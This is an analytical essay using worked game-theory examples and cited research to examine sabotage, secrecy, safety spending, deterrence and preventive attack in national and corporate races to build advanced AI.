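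Hiding a lead hurts the leader even when the lead is small, because a follower that does not know it is behind will try harder. In the two-player race where A has one stage left and B has two, B spends 16.4 on the stage instead of 4.7 if it wrongly thinks that both have two left. Even with its best response, A then nets about 46 instead of 67, assuming that both learn the true standings after the stage. An attack that set A back a stage would lower A's payoff by 49. If B would attack only when it knew it was behind, A should hide its lead when it thinks the chance that B would attack and succeed is above 43%.

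An AI company that hid its progress by holding back its best model would also give up revenue, and it might find it harder to raise money or recruit staff. It could instead release the model and conceal only how much the model had sped up the company's research. Contestants can also benefit from hiding their ability. Gürtler and Münster cite a 2006 model by Ishida in which able contestants do this early on to avoid sabotage later, even when there are only two players.

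Followers can also gain from secrecy. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. A leader that is unsure of its rivals' progress may therefore keep racing, or attack them, even when its lead is safe.

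## Uncertain prizes, shared disaster and the limits of the standard model

Most of the examples so far are static contests, in which everyone chooses once and a single result follows. They rest on five assumptions: everyone knows what the prize is worth, exactly one competitor wins it, the chances of winning add up to one, each competitor decides as a single unit, and the result does losers no harm beyond missing the prize. All five are doubtful for AI, though some would undermine the models more than others if they were false.

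An uncertain prize can be easy to model. If the prize is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, and nobody can find out which until the race is over, risk-neutral competitors will behave as if it were worth 100. Finding out earlier would hurt them. In the first two-player example, where sabotage absorbs any increase in the prize, each competitor nets 5 whether the prize is 100 or 200. If both learned the value before competing, each would net 5 when it was 200 and nothing when it was 0, for an average of 2.5. States may also disagree about what the prize is, which is a harder problem discussed below.

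### When nobody may win

In the conclusion of their 2015 survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler admit that every model with sabotage treats the overall chance that somebody wins as fixed, and they name patent races as a case where it need not be. They add in a footnote that the intuition behind sabotage stays the same if there may be no winner. The direction of the effect does stay the same, but its size can change a great deal.

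Suppose each competitor's chance of winning is its output divided by the total output plus 50, where 50 represents the difficulty of the problem. If two competitors each produce 25, each wins a quarter of the time, and half the time nobody does. Halving the rival's output raises a competitor's chance from 25% to only 28.6%. In the ordinary ratio form, the same attack raises it from 50% to 66.7%.

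Most of the victim's lost chance of winning becomes a greater chance that nobody wins. The difficulty of the problem therefore reduces the attacker's gain from every attack, as a bystander does in Konrad's argument. It reduces the return on productive effort less. An extra unit of effort adds 0.75 percentage points to the chance of winning instead of 1, while destroying a unit of the rival's output adds 0.25 instead of 1. A model that assumes someone will certainly build superintelligence therefore exaggerates the appeal of sabotage to anyone who doubts that assumption.

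### When the winner may cause a disaster

The assumption that losers merely lose fails if advanced AI could harm everybody. Suppose the prize is 100, a disaster destroys the prize and costs everyone 200, and whoever finishes first causes one with probability r. Then

value of winning = 100(1 − r) − 200r

value of losing = −200r

If nobody finishes, everyone gets 0. The table leaves out what the competitors spend.

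| r | Winning | Losing | Even race | Gain from raising own chance from 50% to 67% | Gain from stopping every project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 16.7 | −50 |
| 0.1 | 70 | −20 | 25 | 15 | −25 |
| 0.2 | 40 | −40 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −60 | −25 | 11.7 | 25 |
| 0.4 | −20 | −80 | −50 | 10 | 50 |

An even race is worth 0 to each competitor at r = 0.2 and −25 at r = 0.3, where both would be better off if nobody finished. As the risk grows, each competitor gains more from stopping every project and less from changing who wins.

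The prize gap, 100(1 − r), does not depend on the cost of a disaster. If that cost doubled to 400, the gain from pushing a rival into second place would stay the same, but at r = 0.2 the gain from stopping every project would rise from 0 to 40. A government that comes to fear a larger disaster therefore has a strong new reason to want all projects stopped, including its own, but no new reason to sabotage its way into the lead.

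A state that sabotages its rival's project may not stop its own, though. At r = 0.3, a state that has disabled its only rival gets 10 if it finishes and 0 if it stops. It would prefer that nobody finish only if r were above 1/3. Other states therefore have grounds to doubt a saboteur that claims to be acting for everyone's safety.

States that are behind want to stop the race sooner than leaders do. A competitor whose chance of winning is p prefers that nobody finish if p is below 2r/(1 − r). At r = 0.1 this threshold is about 22%, so a state with a 20% chance of winning would prefer a halt, while a rival with an 80% chance would want to continue.

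The value of racing also depends on who is deciding. Suppose an AI company would get the whole prize if it won but would lose only its assets, worth 20, in a disaster. At r = 0.3, an even race is worth 29 to the company and −25 to its country. A model that treats the two as one competitor can use only one of these values, even though they have opposite signs. Governments are not unified either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also playing an electoral game, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

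### Three arguments about restraint

If one side halts and the other races, the racer gets the value of winning and the other side gets the value of losing. The table therefore also describes a choice between racing and halting. Below r = 0.2, two equal states both prefer the race. Between 0.2 and 1/3, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from a mutual halt but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a nuclear arms race in which building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, a state that gets them first takes 2 from its rival, and if both build them, each ends up 1 worse off in a stand-off. Above r = 1/3, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would do whatever it expected the other to do.

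RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models a similar switch, in which restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The gloomiest of the recent models is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a sunk cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and otherwise a disaster costs each state D. If the follower gets nothing from a safe deployment, the payoffs are

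leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

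With a prize of 100, a disaster cost of 200, a 70% chance of safety and an invented deployment cost of 20, the leader gets −10 and the follower −60, so both want to lead. The suicide region covers prizes from 29 to 114. Doubling the disaster cost raises the upper end to 200 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

A state has a stronger motive for sabotage if it believes it is the safer developer. If each state in the earlier example thinks its own risk is 0.1 and its rival's is 0.3, each values winning at 70 and losing at −60. The gap between these values, which determines the motive for sabotage, is then 130, more than the prize itself. The paper calls the extra incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium".

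The paper proposes sharing the prize or making an unsafe deployer liable. With the numbers above, giving the follower 43% of the prize or imposing a liability of 400 on the leader would delay deployment until it benefited the two states together. The paper concedes that nobody could post collateral for such a liability, which is twice the cost of global ruin.

The cancellation depends on the paper's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster, so someone always deploys. This is reasonable for a race that no one can interrupt. But if a state could reliably stop its rival at a loss of less than 10, it would rather do that and stay out than lead at a loss of 10, so a model of sabotage has to include that option.

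Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) reach a more hopeful result because they treat restraint differently. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its win carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the loss from disaster on the same scale, so the earlier example has C = 2. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, using the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, with all payoffs multiplied by 100.

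| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −6 |
| Race | 45 | 12.5 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. Wagman (2026) makes the same point without a model in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

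With these settings, the race is the only stable outcome if the disaster cost C is below 1.6, and each state pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. The thresholds are sensitive to the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. At 5%, the lower threshold rises to 2.9, so C = 2 would no longer support a pause. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to support. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets, the thresholds at 15% risk fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

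Roussel and colleagues write that racing is most likely to prevail when states are nearly level, but their formulas suggest that parity also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If one state's lead gives it a 73% chance of winning, a mutual pause is stable only when C is above 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain by racing. A mutual race is stable only when C is below 4.3, because the frontrunner risks less by pausing. At parity, both outcomes are stable over a much wider range of C, so expectations matter most in a close race. This gives some support to the argument in a Lawfare essay that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is.

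Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes to show that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. This is decent evidence that C is rising, but it is little help in judging whether any government puts C above 1.6.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, a November 2026 article in Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the disaster example, this could mean either that both states prefer a mutual halt to a race, which is true when r is above 0.2, or that neither would break a halt, which is true only when r is above 1/3. Between these values, restraint needs enforcement. At r = 0.3, a state gains 10 by racing against a rival that has halted, so a penalty above 10 would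 deter it.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Verification would help considerably in a trust dilemma, where each state mainly needs confidence in the other, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only reveals who broke the agreement.

The suicide-region paper and Roussel and colleagues disagree mainly over whether a state that holds back reduces the danger. In the suicide-region model it can't, because its rival deploys anyway. Roussel and colleagues' model gives the cautious state an 18% chance of winning against an equally capable racer, and if it wins, it wins safely. That is plausible if pausing means developing AI more carefully, but hard to believe if it means stopping work. A strict moratorium on both sides would also produce no winner, whereas the model's payoff of 50 for a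 mutual pause depends on one side winning safely.

A halt might also be worth different amounts to the two sides. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If a halt that froze it there were worth −30 to China, it would prefer even the race at r = 0.3, which is worth −25.

### When rivals disagree about the prize

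These models give both states the same prize, but governments may have very different ideas of what they are competing for. Hendrycks and colleagues think AGI could bring dominance, but *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a lower cost than other ways of getting them, and might sometimes fail. James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create.

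CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. The two countries may therefore be competing for different prizes. Suppose A expects winning to bring dominance and values it at 100, while B expects it to bring ordinary economic growth and values it at 10. There is no disaster, and the costs of sabotage are the same as in the first two-player example.

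| What A believes about B | A's effort | A's spending on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| B values winning at 10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| B values winning at 100 | 25 | 20 |

In the first row, B also knows A's view, makes an effort of only 0.7, and A wins 93% of the time. In the second row, A spends more than five times as much in total because it wrongly expects B to compete fiercely. B may then take A's attacks as proof that there is something worth fighting over.

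Rivals may therefore resort to sabotage even if dominance is unachievable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically. They warn that adversaries might still take extreme preventive action if they considered American AI a severe enough threat, and suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In contest terms, this would reduce the rival's loss from coming second. It would work only if the rival believed it, and a static model with known payoffs cannot represent that kind of doubt.

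Anyone using such a model should therefore check whose estimate of the prize it contains. CNAS's argument is a good reason for Washington to value the lead less, but it does not reduce the chance of an attack by a government that disagrees with it.

### Questions a static model cannot answer

A static contest is good for comparing outcomes. It can show who gains from a particular attack, whether a larger disaster changes the motive for sabotage, and how much of the prize the loser would need to receive. The modeller only has to specify what each competitor gets in every outcome, including the one where nobody finishes.

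At r = 0.3, preventing an even race is worth 25 to each competitor, but postponing it for a year is worth only 1.2 if they discount the future at 5% a year and nothing else changes. If safety research lowers r to 0.2 during that year, the delay is also worth 25. The value of an attack that only delays a project therefore depends largely on what people do with the time, which a static model leaves out.

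Time also complicates verification. The suicide-region paper predicts that reliable monitoring will calm a race while both sides are far from finishing, then set off a sprint when one sees that the other is close. Its formulas do not produce this sequence, because they compare payoffs at a single moment. Testing the prediction properly would require a model with stages, like those in the previous section. That model would also need a visible finish, but CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival.

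Private information matters wherever the answer depends on trust. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state needs 79% confidence, but the model does not determine how confident the state will be. To determine that, a modeller must describe what each side can see and whether a state that intends to cheat could send the same reassuring signals as one that does not.

A model of a race with several winners needs a different payoff table as well as more competitors. Suppose the loser also finishes later, each finisher has a separate 20% chance of causing a disaster, and any disaster destroys the first finisher's prize. The chance of at least one disaster is then 36%, and finishing first is worth −8 instead of 40. Stopping the loser from finishing would therefore be worth 48 to the winner. Chowdhury and Gürtler listed sabotage after a contest ends among the subjects still to be studied, and in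 AI it could be the most valuable kind of sabotage.

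## What the threat of sabotage does to spending on safety

A developer can often finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

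When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses

safety = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A third team raises the risk to two thirds, while halving the enmity between two teams removes it. A higher μ makes skill matter more than cutting corners, so teams take more care.

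Teams in this model cannot attack each other. Allowing sabotage would change the trade-off between safety and speed, because safety work gives rivals more time to attack an unfinished project.

### When every month brings a risk of attack

In this invented example, a developer has finished everything except the safety work. If it spends t months on safety, its accident risk is 0.4e^(−0.2t), which falls from 40% with no safety work to 5.4% after ten months. Success is worth 100 and an accident −100. Each month carries a hazard h of losing the project to an attack, which leaves the developer with 0. Its expected payoff is then

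e^(−ht) × (100 − 80e^(−0.2t))

The first factor is the chance that the project survives until launch. The developer should continue until the benefit of a little more safety work no longer exceeds the risk of losing the project. Its accident risk at launch is then

0.5 × h/(h + 0.2)

| Hazard per month | Months of safety work | Accident risk at launch | Project survives to launch | Overall chance of an accident |
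|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9 | 4.5% | 80% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 10% | 71% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 17% | 65% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 25% | 63% | 15.6% |

When the hazard of sabotage rises from 2% to 10%, the developer cuts its safety work from 10.9 months to 4.4. More attacks also stop more projects before they can cause an accident, but the reduction in safety work has a larger effect, and the overall chance of an accident nearly triples. If the developer had still spent 10.9 months on safety, the higher hazard would have lowered that chance to 1.5%. A state that attacks AI projects to prevent accidents could therefore cause more of them if developers expect the attacks and hurry.

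The size of the effect depends on how much an attack harms the victim. Suppose an attack would only delay the project, as most would, and leave the developer with an outcome worth 50. At a 10% hazard, the developer would then spend 7.8 months on safety and accept an 8% accident risk. If the attack instead let a hostile rival win, an outcome worth −40, the developer would spend only 2.7 months on safety and accept a 23% risk.

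The risk of sabotage must also build up over time to make the developer hurry. If rivals planned a single strike that was equally likely whenever the developer launched, the developer would be worse off but would have no extra reason to hurry. Any monthly risk of losing the prize gives the developer a reason to hurry, including the risk that a rival finishes first, so sabotage adds to a pressure that the race already creates.

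### Threats against careless projects only

The threat of sabotage can make a developer spend longer on safety if rivals would attack only projects with too little safety work. Suppose nobody attacks, but each month there is a 10% chance that a rival finishes first and leaves the developer with a payoff of 0. The developer again spends 4.4 months on safety, and its expected payoff is 43. Now suppose its rivals threaten to attack any project that is about to launch with less than ten months of safety work. Waiting ten months lowers the expected payoff to 32.8, but this is still better than launching early if an attack would succeed more than 24% of the time. Waiting cuts the accident risk from 17% to 5.4%.

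The threat works only if rivals can see, early enough to attack, that a project is nearing launch and how much genuine safety work it has done. The developer must also believe that rivals can see this. Rivals don't need perfect information. If attacks always succeed but rivals recognise only half of careless projects, the threat still works as long as they mistakenly attack fewer than 34% of careful ones. If they attack both kinds equally often, being careful doesn't protect the developer, who goes back to 4.4 months.

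Safety work is harder to observe than a data centre, and a developer could run safety tests just for show. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that a red line must be something rivals can monitor, and give the example of training a model with advanced hacking abilities. But a rival enforcing that line would attack any developer whose model had those abilities, however careful the developer was. They also point out that security would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups while being weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress.

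*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a conditional threat. Developers work either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained. Some safe developers sanction a rival's unsafe work by slowing that rival in the next round, which also slows their own work. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, safe work is better for the group once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but without sanctions it prevails only above 78%. Between these values, sanctions reduce unsafe work, and strong ones can help even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. Below 33%, effective sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group.

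In that model, a disaster harms only the careless developer. If it harmed everyone, as in the models of shared disaster, fewer risks would be worth taking and excessive punishment would be less of a concern.

Punishers still need to know roughly how dangerous the technology is, which is difficult early on. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem with a scheme that punishes only developers that promise to work safely and then break the promise. Developers that make no promise can take risks without being punished. This might suit an industry whose failures mostly harm the developers themselves, but a government that feared a global catastrophe would be unlikely to spare a reckless project just because its owner had made no promise.

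### Hardening, secrecy and damaged systems

Hardening takes money and staff from safety work as well as from other research, but it also reduces the pressure to hurry. In the example, the accident risk at launch depends on the ratio of the hazard to the pace of safety work (the 0.2 in the formula). Hardening therefore makes the launch safer if it cuts the hazard by a larger percentage than it slows safety work. If it slows safety work by a quarter and cuts the hazard from 10% to 5%, the accident risk falls from 17% to 12.5%. With the same slowdown, cutting the hazard only to 9% raises the risk to 19%.

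The effect of sabotage on safety may also depend on the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes the outcome more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. The model does not include sabotage, but if its result carries over, attacks that drain resources would make a race more dangerous when there are few developers and less dangerous when there are many.

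Secrecy can protect a project from attack, but it also keeps out independent reviewers who might find faults. If secrecy slowed safety work by a quarter in this way and did not reduce a 10% hazard, the accident risk would rise from 17% to 20%. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that secrecy conflicts with the openness needed for public debate and accountability.

Hiding capabilities rather than safety problems might reduce the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows either team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the model so that the weaker side can win by luck. They found that public knowledge of capabilities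 is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, but cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Hiding capabilities could therefore raise or lower the risk, though any secrecy that hides safety work also defeats a threat aimed only at careless projects.

Damage to the AI itself makes accidents more likely. Someone who poisons training data or corrupts a training run may leave a model that seems to work but behaves unpredictably. Suppose a project with a 4.5% accident risk has a one-in-five chance of hidden damage that raises the risk to 30%. Its average risk is then 9.6%, about twice the original. A saboteur who mainly fears an accident should therefore prefer disabling the computers to tampering with the model.

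Attacks may also make rivals more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example with μ = 1 and no information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a trailing state does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile. Sabotage that made such rivals much more hostile could remove this restraint.

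### The nearest experimental evidence

These effects come from models and arguments, and none of the studies discussed here measured whether a threat of sabotage makes AI developers spend more or less time on safety. The nearest evidence is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people competed in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

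Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it just after their opponent did. The effect of falling behind is less certain, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and their opponent had chosen safe development, the estimates suggest that being behind made the player less likely to choose unsafe development again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these analyses of players' positions and previous moves as exploratory.

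The experiment gives some reason to worry that a careful developer would be tempted to cut corners if it were set back. But players could not attack each other, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a threat of sabotage.

### Slowing the race for everyone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, because neither gains much by hurrying if its rival will disable any project that gets too far ahead. If AI development takes twice as long, researchers have twice as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more capable one replaces it.

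Even an indiscriminate threat of sabotage can make a launch safer, provided it removes more competitive pressure than it adds. Suppose a developer faces an 8% monthly chance that a rival finishes first, so it accepts a 14% accident risk. A threat of sabotage adds a 2% monthly chance of attack, which gives the developer another reason to hurry, but it also slows the rival. If the rival's monthly chance of finishing first falls to 3%, the total hazard falls to 5% and the accident risk to 10%. If it falls only to 7%, the total hazard rises to 9% and the accident risk to 16%.

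The threat of sabotage can remove much of the pressure to race only if the rivals are already racing hard. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American threats of sabotage would have little to slow down and might give China a reason to hurry.

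Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any slowdown to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without large, vulnerable data centres. They also consider the objection that states in a stand-off would want AI that favours their own side and resists its enemies, which could encourage AI to seek power. States would probably want such AI anyway, so the additional danger is uncertain. They conclude that deterrence might raise or lower the overall risk from misaligned AI, but they do not estimate the size of either effect.

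Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium if states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They rate it as high under either light regulation or an American national project to win the race, and low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements. They warn that even if the United States and China credibly gave up trying to dominate each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and build dangerous systems.

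A developer that underestimates the danger may also waste the extra time. Suppose it believes its accident risk without safety work is 10%, when the true risk is 40%. At a monthly hazard of 5% or more, it does no safety work and launches with a 40% risk. If a slower race cuts the hazard to 2%, it spends about four months on safety, but the true risk is still 18%. Convincing it of the true danger would cut the risk to 10% even if the hazard stayed at 5%.

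## When a threat of sabotage deters

A threat of sabotage deters a state if holding back looks better to it than trying to finish. Suppose finishing is worth G to the state and trying costs C. Rivals stop the project with probability q and then inflict a further punishment P. If holding back is worth nothing, the state holds back when

(1 − q)G − qP < C

so q must be above

(G − C)/(G + P)

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. In this case, P is zero. Deterrence by punishment adds losses beyond the failure itself. With invented values of G = 100 and C = 10, denial alone works only if rivals can stop the project at least 90% of the time. If P is 50, stopping it 60% of the time is enough. The table shows the required q for other values, with C still at 10.

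| Value of finishing | No punishment | Punishment of 50 | Punishment of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A government that expects AI to bring world dominance is therefore very hard to deter. If it accepted CNAS's argument that AGI does not automatically bring dominance, it would assign G a lower value, and a weaker threat would be enough to deter it.

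The condition assumes that a stopped project is worth nothing to its owner, but most attacks on AI projects would only delay them. If a delayed project is still worth 40 to its owner, a punishment of 50 deters only when q is above 0.82. Denial alone then cannot deter, even if every attack succeeds, because trying costs 10 and leaves the owner with at least 40.

It is also easier to deter a state from starting than to make it stop. Once the state has spent the 10, it will carry on unless q is above 0.67. Denial alone would make it stop only if it were certain to succeed.

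### Detection, will and success

Three things must happen for rivals to stop a project, so

q = chance of timely detection × chance that rivals then strike × chance that the strike works

If each chance is 0.9, q is 0.73, which is too low for denial alone to deter but high enough with a punishment of 50. Denial alone would require each chance to be about 0.97.

The developer can also change these chances. Suppose it can hide its project by spending 25 instead of 10, which lowers the chance of timely detection from 0.9 to 0.6. Then q falls to 0.49. The state would lose 19 on average from an open attempt but gain 2 from a hidden one, so the threat no longer deters. Anyone testing a deterrence claim should therefore assume the developer will use its best method, which may not be the most obvious one.

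In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller applies deterrence theory to the opposite problem of how a developer can avert attacks on its AGI project. The developer can conceal its facilities to make detection less likely, harden them to make a strike less likely to work, threaten retaliation to weaken its rivals' will to strike, or offer them transparency or shared technology. One state may therefore be trying to deter a rival from finishing an AGI project while the rival tries to deter an attack on it.

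### Whether the threat is credible

A threat is credible only if the state making it would rather strike than accept its rival's success. Let L be its loss if the rival finishes, s the chance that a strike works, and K the full cost of striking, including retaliation. It will strike only if

s × L > K

With L = 100 and s = 0.9, K must be below 90. Suppose the operation itself costs 10 and might start a general war that would cost 1,000. The state would then strike only if it estimated the risk of war at below 8%.

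If everyone knew these values, the developer would know whether a strike would follow. It has to estimate the chance of a strike only because it is unsure of them. If it thinks K is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, it puts the chance of a strike at 90%, as in the example above.

Hardening therefore weakens deterrence in two ways. Suppose it lowers the chance that a strike works from 0.9 to 0.8. That alone would reduce q to 0.65, which is still above the 0.6 needed to deter. But a strike that is less likely to work is also worth making less often, so the developer now expects one only 80% of the time. Together, the two effects reduce q to 0.58, and the threat no longer deters.

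Hardening can also leave rivals with only the most dangerous kinds of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyber attack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the example, a cyber attack with a K of 20 is worthwhile at a 90% chance of success but not at 10%. A missile strike might still work 90% of the time, but a 10% risk of general war would raise K to 110, so the state would not launch it.

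The size of L depends partly on whether the winner can be trusted. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies James Fearon's theory that rational states fight when they have private information about their strength or can't commit to an agreement. This commitment problem applies to any promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, because the winner could break it without penalty.

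Delaney thinks a state that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had also looked into the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation would be so hard to prevent. This disagreement is large enough to change whether a strike is worthwhile. Suppose the other side would lose 200 if its rival gained such an advantage, and 50 by striking. A strike is then worthwhile at a 50% chance, where the expected loss L is 100, but not at 10%, where L is 20.

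### What makes a preventive attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might go to war over AGI. Its four main variables, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

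The shift in power corresponds to L, effectiveness to s, and cost to K. Inevitability matters because a state that expects a war anyway may prefer to fight it before its rival grows stronger. In the example, suppose leaders think there is a 50% chance of an equally costly war later, which a war now would replace. Only half the cost of war then counts against striking, so they would accept a 16% risk that a strike starts a war, instead of 8%.

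According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark adds that slow adoption would reduce the danger, because states that were behind would feel they had time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. These are reasoned judgements about a situation with no close precedent, so they do not supply a value for q.

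The finding about monopolies fits the credibility condition. A state that already has AGI knows how valuable AGI is, and may be able to strike more effectively and defend itself better against retaliation. A state that is behind would be attacking a stronger opponent to prevent something that might never happen, so its threats are less credible. This is a problem for deterrence, because restraining the leader depends on those threats.

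The low probability of war is harder to interpret. It could mean that states would rarely carry out their threats, in which case the threats deter little, or that the threats are so effective that nobody needs to carry them out. To tell the two apart, an analyst would have to estimate the probability of an attack once a rival has crossed the red line, rather than the overall probability.

Making AI infrastructure more resilient is one way to reduce the danger. The later version recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if AGI depends on very large computing sites. But like other hardening, this would weaken any threat meant to hold the developer back. A government has to decide whether it worries more about a war over AI or a rival finishing first.

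### Sparing states that hold back

Restraint is attractive only if it brings safety. Suppose rivals mistakenly strike a restrained state with probability m, and it loses P when they do. Holding back is then worth −mP instead of nothing, and the state holds back if

qG + (q − m)P > G − C

With m = 0.2 and P = 50, a state that holds back loses an average of 10 to mistaken strikes, and the required q rises from 0.6 to 0.67. The threat still works at q = 0.73, but it would fail if the probability of a mistaken strike were above about 39%.

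As with threats against careless projects, even a severe punishment does not deter states from breaking the rules if rivals strike compliant states just as often. Better intelligence about who is breaking the rules can therefore be worth more than extra weapons.

A state that holds back must also consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival will finish if this state holds back or fails, and that this state would then lose 60. The required q is then 0.64, or 0.70 with the mistaken strikes included, so a q of 0.73 leaves very little margin. Barnett and Scher write that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. If only one side has both, the other has reason to fear that it will gain nothing by holding back.

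In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the model, assurance could work by lowering m or the chance that a rival finishes. Either change makes restraint more attractive without making any strike more likely.

### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries adopt a policy of sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Finally, cumulative risks such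 as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

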